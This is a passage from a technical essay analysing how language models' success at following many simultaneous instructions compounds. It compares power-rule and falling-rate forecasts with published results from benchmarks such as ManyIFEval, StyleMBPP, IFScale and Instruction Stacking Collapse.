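| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 48% (46–51) | 48% | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 43% (41–46) | 39% | +4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 43% (41–46) | 38% | +5 |
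| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 25% (23–26) | 19% | +6 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 20% (19–21) | 21% | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75% | 6% (5.3–6.0) | 2% | +4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 5% (4.6–5.3) | 4% | +1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 4% (3.5–4.0) | 2% | +2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55% | 0.3% (0.2–0.3) | 0% | 0 |

The predicted joint rates miss the observed ones by 2.6 points on average, and the observed rates range from zero to 78%. That is close for a calculation that uses one input per model. The calculation also explains why models with similar IFEval scores can differ so much here. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B score 86%, 84% and 84% on IFEval, which has one to three instructions per prompt. With ten instructions, their in-prompt rates are 87%, 85% and 75%. Qwen is ten points behind GPT-4o, but it follows all ten instructions about a tenth as often.

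Rounding in the per-instruction rates matters most for the best models. An error of half a percentage point changes the prediction by about four points when the rate is 98%, but by less than half a point when it is 75%. Rounding could account for the whole difference between the predicted and observed results for o3-mini at all three settings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B.

For o3-mini at high effort, the joint rate narrows the range. If 78 of 100 responses pass everything, the other 22 each contain at least one failure. That is at least 22 failures in 1,000 instructions, so the true in-prompt rate is at most about 97.8% and the prediction cannot be much above 80%. The in-prompt rate rounds to 98%, so it is at least 97.5%, and the 22 failed responses contain at most about 25 failures. Nearly every failed response therefore broke exactly one instruction, so failures did not cluster much.

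The prediction is above the observed joint rate in eleven of the twelve rows, a pattern that unequal difficulty would produce. The clearest misses are for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B. These misses are too large to be explained by rounding, and are roughly two to three times the sampling error expected with 216 prompts.

A moderate spread in per-instruction success rates could produce the power rule's largest error. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 followed nine instructions 92% of the time and the tenth 40% of the time. Its average would be 87%, as published, and the product would be 19%, which is the observed joint rate. The joint rate would also fall below the power rule's prediction if following one instruction made it harder to follow another in the same response, and the averages alone cannot show which explanation is right. The error for the product of separate rates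 would distinguish them, but Harada and colleagues do not report it for the four models outside the estimator comparison.

Those four models also fit less well. With ten instructions, the power rule is off by an average of 1.5 points on the six models in the comparison and 3.7 points on the other six rows. The two-point error of the in-prompt product therefore comes from models on which even the cruder power rule works well, and it may not apply to the others.

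GPT-4o, the exception in the other direction, followed all ten instructions in 46 of 216 prompts (21.3%), slightly more than the highest prediction consistent with the rounded success rates. If its success rates vary as much between instruction types when ten instructions are given together as when each is given alone, the product of the ten-instruction rates is about 18%, three points below the observed figure. The gap may arise because some prompts made every instruction easier to follow or because some sets of instructions were easier than others, but it could also be chance.

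### The other prompt lengths

A match with ten instructions could be a coincidence, so it helps to check shorter prompts too. With five instructions, the same calculation misses by 1.8 points on average. Seven predictions are too high and five are too low, so the errors are less one-sided than with ten instructions. Rounding could explain most of them.

For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the power rule stays within about two points of the observed joint rate at every length from two to ten. GPT-4o's predicted and observed rates are both 73% with three instructions, 46% with six and 29% with nine. Unequal difficulty and clustered failures cause errors of opposite sign, but large errors would be unlikely to cancel so consistently because they grow at different rates. In relative terms, the error from unequal difficulty grows roughly in line with the number of instructions, while the error from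 clustered failures grows more like the number of pairs, which rises from 10 to 45 between five instructions and ten. If the two errors were large and cancelled at five instructions, they would no longer cancel at ten.

For DeepSeek-V3, the power rule's prediction is within two percentage points of the observed joint rate up to seven instructions, then about six points too high at eight, nine and ten. If only the shorter prompts had been tested, the rule would have seemed to fit this model as well as it fits GPT-4o. For Qwen2.5-72B, the prediction is too high at every length from three instructions upwards. The gap in points stays modest, but the relative error becomes large. With nine instructions, the rule predicts 9.5%, and the observed rate is 4%.

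Whether absolute or relative error matters more depends on how a developer uses the estimate. An error of four percentage points is harmless when choosing between a model that succeeds half the time and one that almost never does. But the power rule overestimates how often Qwen2.5-72B follows all ten instructions by a factor of nearly three. It predicts about 12 successes in 216 prompts, while the published rate corresponds to four or five.

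### Models since replaced

All of these results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of ManyIFEval on models from 2026, and Kutomanov's review of the field cites only the original figures. Xu and colleagues and Vasileva test the product on newer models, but they use their own tasks and instructions, so we can't tell from their results whether the fit on ManyIFEval has changed.

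A rerun with the same ten instructions might also be a weak test of the product. If a model followed each instruction 99.5% of the time, the product would be 95.1%, while the lowest possible joint rate would be 95.0% and the highest 99.5%. Failures that cluster could still raise the joint rate noticeably above the product, but failures that avoid one another could lower it by only about 0.1 points, too little to detect. A new benchmark would need harder instructions, or many more of them, to test the product as severely as the 2024 models' results did.

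## When each instruction is followed less often in company

With a single instruction in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B each follow it 95% of the time on ManyIFEval. With ten instructions, the rate of following all of them ranges from 48% for Claude to 2% for Qwen. If the 95% rate held in longer prompts, the power rule would give all three models a rate of $0.95^{10}$, or 60%.

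Most of the difference comes from how much each model's per-instruction success rate falls as the prompt gets longer. The table also includes Gemma 2 2B, the weakest model in the test.

| Model | Rate with one instruction | Rate with ten | Forecast from the rate with one | Forecast from the rate with ten | Observed joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
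| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 11% | 0.3% | 0% |

Even Claude's two-point drop lowers the forecast by 11 points. Qwen's 20-point drop lowers it by 54, leaving only about four points attributable to unequal difficulty and dependence.

As instructions are added, per-instruction success rates tend to fall less for models that reason before they answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate falls three points between one instruction and ten, while DeepSeek-V3's falls nine. Harada and colleagues found that R1 goes through the instructions one by one in its reasoning and plans how to meet each. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet maintains its rate without reasoning first, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

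### The same mix of instructions at every length

Single-instruction rates are an unreliable basis for a forecast. Each comes from 216 responses, so a measured rate of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Within one standard error, the forecast for following all of ten instructions ranges from 51% (0.935^10) to 70% (0.965^10). The mix of instruction types also differs between short and long prompts. Llama 3.1 8B appears to improve from 82% with one instruction to 88% with two, which could be due to chance or a change in the mix.

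In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy of IBM avoid the second problem. They gave each of 538 IFEval tasks ten compatible instructions, drawn from 26 types, then made shorter versions by deleting instructions at random. Their prompts with two instructions therefore contain, on average, the same mix of types as their prompts with ten.

The per-instruction rates still fell as prompts included more instructions. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the five models, followed 88% of instructions in prompts with two and 66% in prompts with ten. Mixtral 8x7B, the weakest, went from 56% to 39%. Under the power rule, Llama would follow all ten instructions in 28% of its responses at a per-instruction rate of 88%, but in less than 2% at 66%.

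Elder and colleagues attribute part of the decline to "soft conflicts", pairs of instructions that are difficult but not impossible to follow together. Their example is a pair that asks for at least 300 words and forbids repeating any word. To find such pairs, they gave the model each pair from a prompt separately and counted the responses that broke at least one instruction. A prompt's score is the sum of these counts divided by its number of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten.

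That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Each instruction belongs to one pair when there are two instructions and to nine pairs when there are ten, so the score would grow about ninefold even if no pair became harder. Dividing the published scores by the number of pairs per instruction gives between 0.22 and 0.24 at every length. Read as a failure rate, this is about how often at least one of two independent instructions would fail if each were followed 88% of the time, since $1 - 0.88^2 = 0.23$. We therefore can't tell from the score whether instructions conflict or are hard by themselves. Some pairs probably do conflict, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall from 88% to 66% those conflicts cause.

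### How a falling rate compounds

Suppose that every added instruction multiplies the in-prompt rate by the same factor $r$, starting from an isolated rate $a$. With $n$ instructions, the in-prompt rate is then $a\,r^{\,n-1}$. If successes are independent and all instructions are equally hard, the joint rate is

$$J_n = \left(a\,r^{\,n-1}\right)^n = a^n\, r^{\,n(n-1)}$$

The factor $a^n$ is the isolated power rule. The other factor has roughly the square of $n$ in its exponent, so it matters little in short prompts and dominates in long ones. The ratio between one joint rate and the next shows why:

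$$\frac{J_{n+1}}{J_n} = a\,r^{\,2n}$$

The model follows the new instruction at a rate of $a\,r^{\,n}$. Adding it also multiplies the rate for each of the $n$ earlier instructions by $r$, which lowers the product of the rates by another factor of $r^{\,n}$. Each added instruction therefore removes a larger share of the remaining successes than the one before, whereas the share would stay constant if the rate were fixed.

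For Qwen2.5-72B, $r$ is $(0.75/0.95)^{1/9}$, or about 0.974. With this value, the formula stays within two percentage points of Qwen's published per-instruction rate at every length from one to ten. It implies that the chance of following every instruction with two instructions is 90% of the chance with one, while the chance with ten is only 59% of the chance with nine. For ten instructions, $a^{10}$ is 0.60 and $r^{90}$ is about 0.09, which gives the 6% in the table.

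The decline in the rate lowers the chance of success more than the failures that occur even with one instruction once $n$ exceeds $1 + \ln a / \ln r$. For Qwen this threshold is about three instructions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose $r$ is about 0.998, it is about 23, well beyond the range of the benchmark. In short prompts, an isolated rate may therefore be a good enough input for one model and useless for another.

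If the decline continued in this way, a forecast based on any fixed positive rate would be too high once there were enough instructions. For any positive number $b$, the ratio $J_n / b^n$ would approach zero as $n$ grows. A developer who lowered the assumed rate from 95% to 85% as a margin of safety would only delay the point at which the forecast becomes too high.

Measured rates don't always follow this formula. Gemma 2 2B's rate falls 15 points over its first four additional instructions and only 10 over the next five. When the formula is fitted to the model's rates at one and ten instructions, its value at four is almost six points too high. But the formula has worked well on pooled data. Vasileva fits it to 15 newer models with $a = 72.0\%$ and $r = 0.922$, although $r$ ranges from 0.721 to 0.977 across individual models.

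### Forecasting ten instructions from five

Developers will often have results for short prompts and want to know what happens in longer ones. Harada and colleagues tested this with their logistic regression on the number of instructions, which ignores per-instruction rates and fits a curve directly to the joint rate:

$$\ln\frac{J_n}{1-J_n} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n$$

When they fitted it to prompts with up to nine instructions, its forecast of the joint rate for ten was off by an average of 3 percentage points across six models. The error was 9 points when they fitted it to prompts with up to seven instructions, and 15 with up to five. The joint rate for ten instructions averaged only 19%, so a forecast that is off by 15 points is nearly useless.

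The failed forecasts lacked data from longer prompts, and collecting more short ones would not have helped much. In a separate test on GPT-4o, about 500 training prompts (50 tasks at each of the ten lengths) were enough for stable estimates.

The published errors are absolute, so they don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Fitting the same curve to the published joint rates for one to five instructions shows which. The table compares this curve's forecast for ten instructions with two others. One assumes that the per-instruction rate stays the same as when an instruction is given alone. The other assumes that the rate keeps falling by the same factor as it did between one instruction and five, and raises the extrapolated rate to the tenth power.

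| Model | Fixed isolated rate | Logistic curve | Falling rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 19% | 47% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66% | 17% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 7% | 16% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average error, in points | 22 | 11 | 3 | |

The fixed rate overestimates success for every model. The logistic curve greatly underestimates it for the three strongest models and is nearly right for the others, which explains why the errors Harada and colleagues report vary so much between models.

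The shape of the logistic curve explains this. The curve starts high, steepens until the joint rate reaches 50%, and then flattens towards zero, losing a nearly constant share of what is left with each instruction. Claude's joint rate with five instructions was still 72%, so the short prompts covered only the upper part of the curve. The fit implies that each further instruction will eventually eliminate 38% of the remaining successes, but between five and ten instructions, Claude lost about 8% of them with each added instruction.

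The falling-rate forecast does better because it uses more of the data. A response to five instructions gives one observation of joint success but five of individual success, and the individual results show that Claude's rate was barely changing while Gemma's was dropping quickly. The forecast still depends on the unreliable single-instruction rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, an odd rise between one instruction and two hides a decline, and the forecast is 8 points too high. For o3-mini at high effort, which is not in the table, the rate fell from 100% to 98% and then stopped falling. The forecast assumes the fall continues through ten instructions, so it predicts a joint rate of 63%, but the observed rate was 78%.

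The comparison is also somewhat easy for all three methods, because the short and long prompts share the same task descriptions. Harada and colleagues forecast results for new tasks, which is harder and may be why their error for the logistic curve was 15 points rather than 11. Still, the gap between 11 and 3 is large enough that recording per-instruction results at several lengths seems worthwhile, even for a developer who cares only about the joint rate.

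Even a good extrapolation method cannot predict a sudden change. In StyleMBPP, the companion code benchmark, some models almost stop following a line-length limit when five other rules are added. A developer could not have foreseen this from such a model's results for that rule alone.

### Up to 500 keywords

The largest tests measure whether rates keep falling smoothly over hundreds of instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, in which a model must write a business report that includes every word from a list of 10 to 500. A program checks for each word. Of the 20 models tested, from seven providers, the best included 68% of the words when the list had 500.

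IFScale measures a per-instruction rate, not a joint rate. It would also be a poor source for joint rates, because each model wrote only five reports at each list length. The share of reports that followed every instruction could only be a multiple of 20%.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three ways in which the rate declines:

- **Threshold decay.** OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, included nearly every word up to a list of 150 or more, and then got steadily worse.
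- **Linear decay.** GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost roughly the same number of points with every addition to the list.
- **Exponential decay.** Claude 3.5 Haiku and Meta's Llama 4 Scout dropped quickly at first and levelled off at between 7% and 15%.

Only the third shape resembles $a\,r^{\,n-1}$, and even there the formula approaches zero while the actual rates level off. Threshold decay is the hardest to forecast from short prompts. A test of o3 with up to 100 words would have shown almost no decline, and no curve fitted to those results could have predicted where the steeper decline begins.

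When the list is long, models with nearly perfect per-instruction rates can also have very different joint rates. For 150 words, the power rule gives 86% if the model includes each word 99.9% of the time, and 22% if it includes each one 99% of the time. Those two models would look almost identical on a chart of the share of words included.

Although the instructions are all of the same kind, their difficulty varies somewhat with their position in the list. When the list had 150 to 200 words, models missed words from the last third noticeably more often than words from the first third. The difference shrank again in the longest lists, where models missed words throughout.

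Kutomanov also applies his objection about instructions that share one text to IFScale. Listing 500 words would be easy, but IFScale rejects responses that only list them, so the difficulty is fitting the words into one coherent report. With 500 keywords, o3's reports were about 1,500 tokens long (tokens are the units in which models produce text), so about one token in three had to be a keyword. A success rate measured for one instruction alone gives the wrong forecast whether the model is losing track of the list or the writing task has become harder.

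In his own experiment with word-replacement rules, the rate depended on more than the number of instructions, even though the instructions were all alike. With eight rules and a text of eight distinct words, all of which needed replacing, GPT-4o mini got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 distinct words, it got nearly all of them right, although the text was longer. A value of $r$ measured on one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to its value on another.

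A follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), points out that the score in that experiment combined two kinds of failure. A model could apply a rule wrongly, or lose its place in the text by mixing up lines or stopping early. Losing its place can spoil many replacements in the same response, so failures of this kind cluster.

The models in IFScale are from 2025 or earlier. Arize, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, reran the task with the leading models of 2026, and its blog post *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* indicates that they do much better. The rerun also measures the share of words included.

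### Ten to 160 rules

The best evidence on joint rates in long prompts is Eliav's preprint, which tested five models on writing a short essay under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 and 160 rules. Five rules were the same in every prompt: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules, spread over four ways of formatting the rules and two places to put them.

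With 80 rules, almost no responses followed every rule. Three models produced no fully compliant responses, Qwen 27B produced one and Gemini 3.5 Flash produced three. Kutomanov's review repeats this finding from Eliav, so the two papers contain only one measurement.

The decline could in principle come from multiplication alone, with each rule's success rate staying the same. Eliav's design makes it possible to check, even though the mix of rules changes with length. Let $F$ be the product of the rates for the five permanent rules and $w$ the rate for an average word rule. If the rates are constant and successes are independent, then

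$$J_{10} = F\,w^5, \qquad J_{20} = F\,w^{15}, \qquad J_{40} = F\,w^{35} = J_{20}\left(\frac{J_{20}}{J_{10}}\right)^2$$

We can therefore predict the joint rate for 40 rules from the joint rates for 10 and 20, without knowing $F$ or $w$. The same reasoning gives a prediction for 80 rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules, predicted | 40 rules, observed | 80 rules, predicted | 80 rules, observed |
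|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 67% | 31% | 43% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 29% | 12% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 17% | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 12% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

All five models succeed less often than constant per-instruction rates would predict. For Sonnet 5 with 80 rules, constant rates imply that about 31 of 160 essays would follow every rule, but none did. At 40 rules, the shortfall is well beyond sampling error for both Claude models and Gemini, while the two Qwen models' results are compatible with constant rates.

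The most likely explanation for the shortfall is that the models followed each rule less often in longer lists, as they did on ManyIFEval. Shared difficulty cannot explain the shortfall, because it would make the joint rate fall more slowly than predicted.

Broken output also contributed to Gemini's decline. When the rules came as prose or as a table, its per-rule success rate fell sharply from 40 rules onwards, and with prose at 40 rules it was 18 points below the rate for plain text. Eliav read the affected responses and found that many contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal checking of the rules. Such a response fails many rules at once, so this part of the decline did not come from the model overlooking rules one at a time.

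The position of the rules in the prompt also changed the per-rule rate. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Haiku's rate by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7. A developer who measures in-prompt rates in one position can't assume they hold in the other.

The result at 80 rules, which Eliav calls "a hard floor rather than a gradual asymptote", is close to what multiplication alone would produce. A model that follows each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time would satisfy all of them in 1.7% of its responses, or about three essays in 160. At 160 rules the figure is 0.03%. From 80 rules upwards, the joint rate is therefore too close to zero to distinguish a model that follows 95% of its rules from one that follows half, and only the per-rule rate can show whether performance is still getting worse.

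## Code style rules and conflicting rules: where averages and products fail

When a prompt contains six style rules for Python code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet follows 80% of them on average. By the power rule, it should follow all six in 26% of its programs, but it does so in only 1%. The same calculation was right for this model on ManyIFEval's writing tasks, even with ten instructions.

### Six style rules for Python

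The code results come from StyleMBPP, which Harada and colleagues built from a set of 500 short programming problems. They wrote six versions of each problem, with one to six of these rules:

- Include the notice of the MIT License, a standard text that lets others reuse the code.
- Indent with exactly two spaces and no tabs.
- Give every function a docstring, a short text that describes its purpose.
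- Do not use == or != to compare a value with True, False or None.
- Keep every line to 79 characters or fewer.
- Use variable names of at least three characters.

Programs check whether the code follows each rule and run functional tests to see whether it works. The models' code passes the functional tests about as often with six rules as with one, so adding rules mainly reduces compliance with the style rules.

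Every six-rule prompt contains the same six rules, so differences in the mix of rules cannot explain an error at that length. The table compares forecasts based on the published average rates with the observed joint rates.

| Model | Rate with one rule | Rate with six | Forecast from the rate with one | Forecast from the rate with six | Observed joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 94% | 65% | 69% | 68% |
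| o3-mini (high effort) | 95% | 87% | 74% | 43% | 37% |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 96% | 82% | 78% | 30% | 18% |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 95% | 82% | 74% | 30% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 82% | 83% | 30% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 74% | 53% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 69% | 40% | 11% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 63% | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69% | 73% | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 80% | 78% | 26% | 1% |
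| DeepSeek-V3 | 92% | 74% | 61% | 16% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 61% | 43% | 5% | 0% |

Even with in-prompt rates, the power rule is off by ten points on average, compared with 2.6 points for ten writing instructions. Nearly all the errors are overestimates.

The power rule seems to fit Qwen2.5-72B perfectly, but only with six rules. With four, it predicts 27% and the model achieves 19%. With five, it predicts 19% and the model achieves 13%.

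The power rule can fail even when the average rate barely changes. Llama 3.1 8B follows between 62% and 65% of the rules however many it is given, but with four rules its joint rate is 8%, about half of the predicted 17%. Harada and colleagues found that Llama and the two Gemma models almost never get the indentation right, so they fail nearly every prompt that contains that rule.

### Why the product survives

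Claude's problem is line length. It keeps to the 79-character limit 97% of the time when that is the only rule, but 2% of the time when the other five rules are present. Gemini 1.5 Pro drops from 99% to 20% on the same limit.

For Claude's six rates to average 80%, the other five must average about 96%. The product of all six is then at most

$$0.956^5 \times 0.02 \approx 0.016$$

This is very close to the observed 1%, so unequal difficulty accounts for nearly all of the power rule's 25-point error.

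Across the six models in the estimator comparison, the product of in-prompt rates differs from the joint rate with six rules by one percentage point on average. Much of that agreement is automatic, because neither the product nor the joint rate can exceed the lowest single rate. For Claude that rate is 2%, so the two could not differ by more than two points however the failures overlapped. Three of the other models also have joint rates of 2% or less, which leaves GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the only real tests. Gemini's product is at most about 15%, and its joint rate is 13%. Since the joint rate could have been anywhere from zero to 20%, this is fairly good evidence for the product.

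The results with three rules are more informative because the six models' joint rates range from 24% to 79%. The product of in-prompt rates differs from the joint rate by five percentage points on average, and sampling noise in the 257 test prompts would account for only about two.

The beta-binomial model does much worse with six rules, missing by 19 points on average, because it can't predict a joint rate below the average per-rule rate raised to the sixth power, and most of the observed joint rates are lower than that. Logistic regression on the number of rules misses by five points if its training data include six-rule prompts. When trained only on prompts with one to three rules, it misses by 14 points on six-rule prompts, and its predictions have a correlation of only 0.28 with the observed rates.

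### GPT-4o, the exception

GPT-4o is the one model for which isolated rates are enough. Given one rule at a time, it always includes the licence notice, always indents correctly and always writes docstrings. Its rates for the other three rules are 99.2% for comparisons, 86.8% for line length and 79.4% for variable names. The product is

$$0.992 \times 0.868 \times 0.794 \approx 0.68$$

and GPT-4o follows all six rules in 68% of its programs.

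The exact match is less impressive than it looks, because three of the rules were always followed and a fourth almost always, so the joint rate depends almost entirely on the other two. If each rule's success rate stayed the same when the rules were combined, the joint rate could only be between 65% and 79%. The match does suggest that programs rarely broke both the line limit and the naming rule, because more overlap would have pushed the joint rate towards 79%.

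Across the six models, the product of the success rates measured with one rule at a time is off by 31 points on average, with a standard deviation of 32. It is almost exactly right for GPT-4o and probably more than 70 points too high for Claude, even though Claude's average success rate with one rule is higher than GPT-4o's.

### One clash could explain Claude's decline

Claude's results for two to five rules suggest that the line limit clashes with just one of the other rules. Claude may instead find the limit harder to follow with every rule added, but that explanation is more complicated.

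Suppose that Claude always breaks the line limit when that other rule is also present, that it otherwise follows each rule 96% of the time, which is its average with one rule, and that StyleMBPP uses every combination of rules equally often. The share of prompts containing the clashing pair rises from one in fifteen with two rules to all of them with six. These assumptions give the following predictions without using any more of the data.

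| Rules | Prompts with the clashing pair | Per-instruction rate, predicted | Observed | Joint rate, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 93% | 91% | 86% | 84% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 88% | 71% | 67% |
| 4 | 40% | 86% | 86% | 51% | 48% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% | 84% | 27% | 29% |
| 6 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 1% |

Every prediction is within four percentage points of the observed rate. Assuming a clash with two other rules would fit worse, because only one in six five-rule sets would then be without a clash, while Claude's joint rate with five rules is 29%.

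Harada and colleagues do not name a rule that causes the drop, but the licence notice is a plausible candidate. In a common layout of the MIT License, one line has 78 characters. Putting it in a Python comment adds a hash sign and a space, which makes it one character longer than the 79-character limit. A model could satisfy both rules by breaking that line earlier, but one that reproduces the licence from memory would almost always exceed the limit.

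If this explanation is right, the product can be accurate on average but wrong for every set of rules that includes the line limit. With five rules per prompt, there are six possible sets. Four contain both clashing rules, one has the line limit without its partner, and one lacks the line limit. Claude would keep to the limit in about a fifth of the prompts that include it, so the in-prompt product would predict a joint rate of about 16% for each of those five sets. The true rates would be zero for four of them and about 82% for the fifth, which average to about 16%. The prediction would not help a developer choose between these sets.

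### Pairs that a model could satisfy but doesn't

Testing instructions two at a time makes a clash much easier to find. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* tests all 231 pairs of 22 instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each pair, it compares how often a model follows both instructions with $P(A)P(B)$, the product of the success rates when each instruction is given alone.

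Of the 15 logically impossible pairs, nine combine valid JSON with something that JSON doesn't allow, such as a separate closing line. Three combine all-lower-case text with a label that contains a capital letter. Two combine a code block around the whole response with a required opening or closing line outside it. The last pair requires at most 50 words and at least 150.

On Sonnet 4.6, 26 of the 216 remaining pairs (12.0%) have a joint rate significantly below the product. This share is only a rough estimate, because it lies just outside the printed 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. The counts are 34 pairs (16%) for Gemini and 23 (11%) for GPT-5-mini.

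Some of the shortfalls are enormous. These are among the largest for Sonnet 4.6:

| Pair | Isolated rates | Product | Observed joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON; first line of at most ten words | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Exactly five bullet points; an "Assumptions" section with at least two items | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A closing "Summary:" line; a "Confidence:" line | 100%, 95% | 95% | 0% |
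| Three numbered citations; at least two named sources | 90%, 85% | 77% | 5% |
| At most 50 words; a "Reasoning" heading | 100%, 100% | 100% | 40% |

A model could satisfy both instructions in each of these pairs by slightly adjusting how it follows one of them. For example, it could put the JSON's opening brace on its own line, or count the assumptions among the five bullet points. Each instruction is easy to follow alone, but the model's usual way of following one breaks the other.

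The published rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 responses per pair. That is enough to detect a drop from 100% to zero, but too few to detect most differences of about ten points. The 12% therefore probably includes only the severe conflicts.

These shortfalls also do not prove that the successes are dependent, because the product uses isolated rates. Suppose the model always writes valid JSON and always ignores the limit on the first line. Its in-prompt rates are then 100% and 0%, and their product matches the joint rate of zero. If it instead follows one instruction in half of its responses and the other in the remaining half, the in-prompt product is 25% but the joint rate is still zero, so the successes are negatively dependent. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* gives the joint rates for these pairs but not the separate in-prompt rates, so we can't tell which case applies.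 The in-prompt product still works for Claude on StyleMBPP because Claude breaks the line limit almost every time.

### The JSON example and the synergies

A single prompt can contain several conflicts. In one printed example, GPT-5-mini received a request for advice with eight instructions and answered with a 29-word JSON object. The answer satisfied the instructions on JSON, length, mentioning a year and using the word "therefore". It failed those requiring a closing summary line, an "Assumptions" heading, a short first line and lower-case text.

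*Instruction Stacking Collapse* attributes all four failures to the choice of JSON, but only two of the failed instructions, the summary line and the heading, appear in its list of instructions that JSON rules out. JSON can be entirely lower-case and can have a short first line, so the other two failures were avoidable.

On Sonnet 4.6, 42 pairs are synergies, meaning they do better than the product predicts, and 41 are conflicts (26 satisfiable pairs and the 15 impossible ones). Many of the synergies involve the instruction to name at least two sources, perhaps because the other instruction requires a section where the sources fit. Part of the effect could also come from the verifier, which may detect sources more easily in a clearly marked section. In a check against human labels, it rejected three of 15 responses that people accepted.

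Synergies and conflicts between instructions are about equally common, but conflicts can have much larger effects. Sonnet names two sources 85% of the time when that is the only instruction, so a second instruction can raise the joint rate at most 15 points above the product, while a conflict can lower a joint rate by as much as 100 points.

The pairs that conflict also differ between models. The rank correlations between the models' results are only 0.23 to 0.28, even though the results include the 15 impossible pairs, which should rank near the bottom for every model. A list of conflicts from one model is therefore a weak predictor of which pairs will conflict in another.

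### Why the larger stacks cannot test the product

The main experiment in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* combines up to 20 of the 22 instructions at random, without screening out impossible pairs. The list of impossible pairs is enough to work out how often a random stack avoids them:

| Instructions | Stacks without an impossible pair |
|---|---|
| 3 | 84% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 16 | 0.5% |
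| 20 | 0% |

With twenty instructions, at least two must fail, so any model's joint rate is zero and its per-instruction rate cannot exceed 90%. Comparing the product with the joint rate on these stacks would mostly measure how the stacks were drawn.

The headline results use the per-instruction rate instead. It falls from about 96% with one instruction to 60% with twenty for Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. The abstract attributes this drop to conflicts between pairs of instructions, but GPT-5-mini has the fewest conflicts and the steepest decline. Some other effect of long lists must cause most of its failures.

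### When a conflict matters for the joint rate

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prompts with up to 20 constraints on marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts. They looked for conflicts by calculating the correlation between the scores for each pair of constraints. For one pair, replying in JSON and starting the text with a fixed marker, the correlation is −0.53 for Qwen3 8B and +0.63 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These two constraints therefore appear to conflict for Qwen but reinforce each other for Claude.

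Neither correlation makes a practical difference to the joint rate. Both models follow each of these constraints in at least 99.6% of the responses that call for it. If those rates hold when the two appear together, the joint rate must be within half a percentage point of the product. The correlations probably reflect partial credit, since the scoring programs give marks between 0 and 1 before converting them to pass or fail.

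For two instructions with in-prompt rates $p$ and $q$, a correlation $\rho$ between passes shifts the joint rate away from the product by

$$\rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

A given correlation shifts the joint rate furthest from the product when both instructions fail fairly often. Llama 3.3 70B reaches a required level of readability in 81% of responses and uses the required keywords in 89%. Purpura and colleagues report a correlation of −0.28 for that pair. If that correlation held for passes and fails, the joint rate would be about 69%, three points below the product of 72%. A weak conflict between two instructions that often fail can therefore lower the joint rate more than a strong conflict between two that almost never fail.

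### Code rules chosen not to clash

The power rule may still suit code, despite its failures on StyleMBPP. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on Python problems with one to five style rules. The paper states that each added instruction reduces the chance of satisfying all of them multiplicatively, which would produce exponential decay. It does not test this claim, but its published rates make a test possible.

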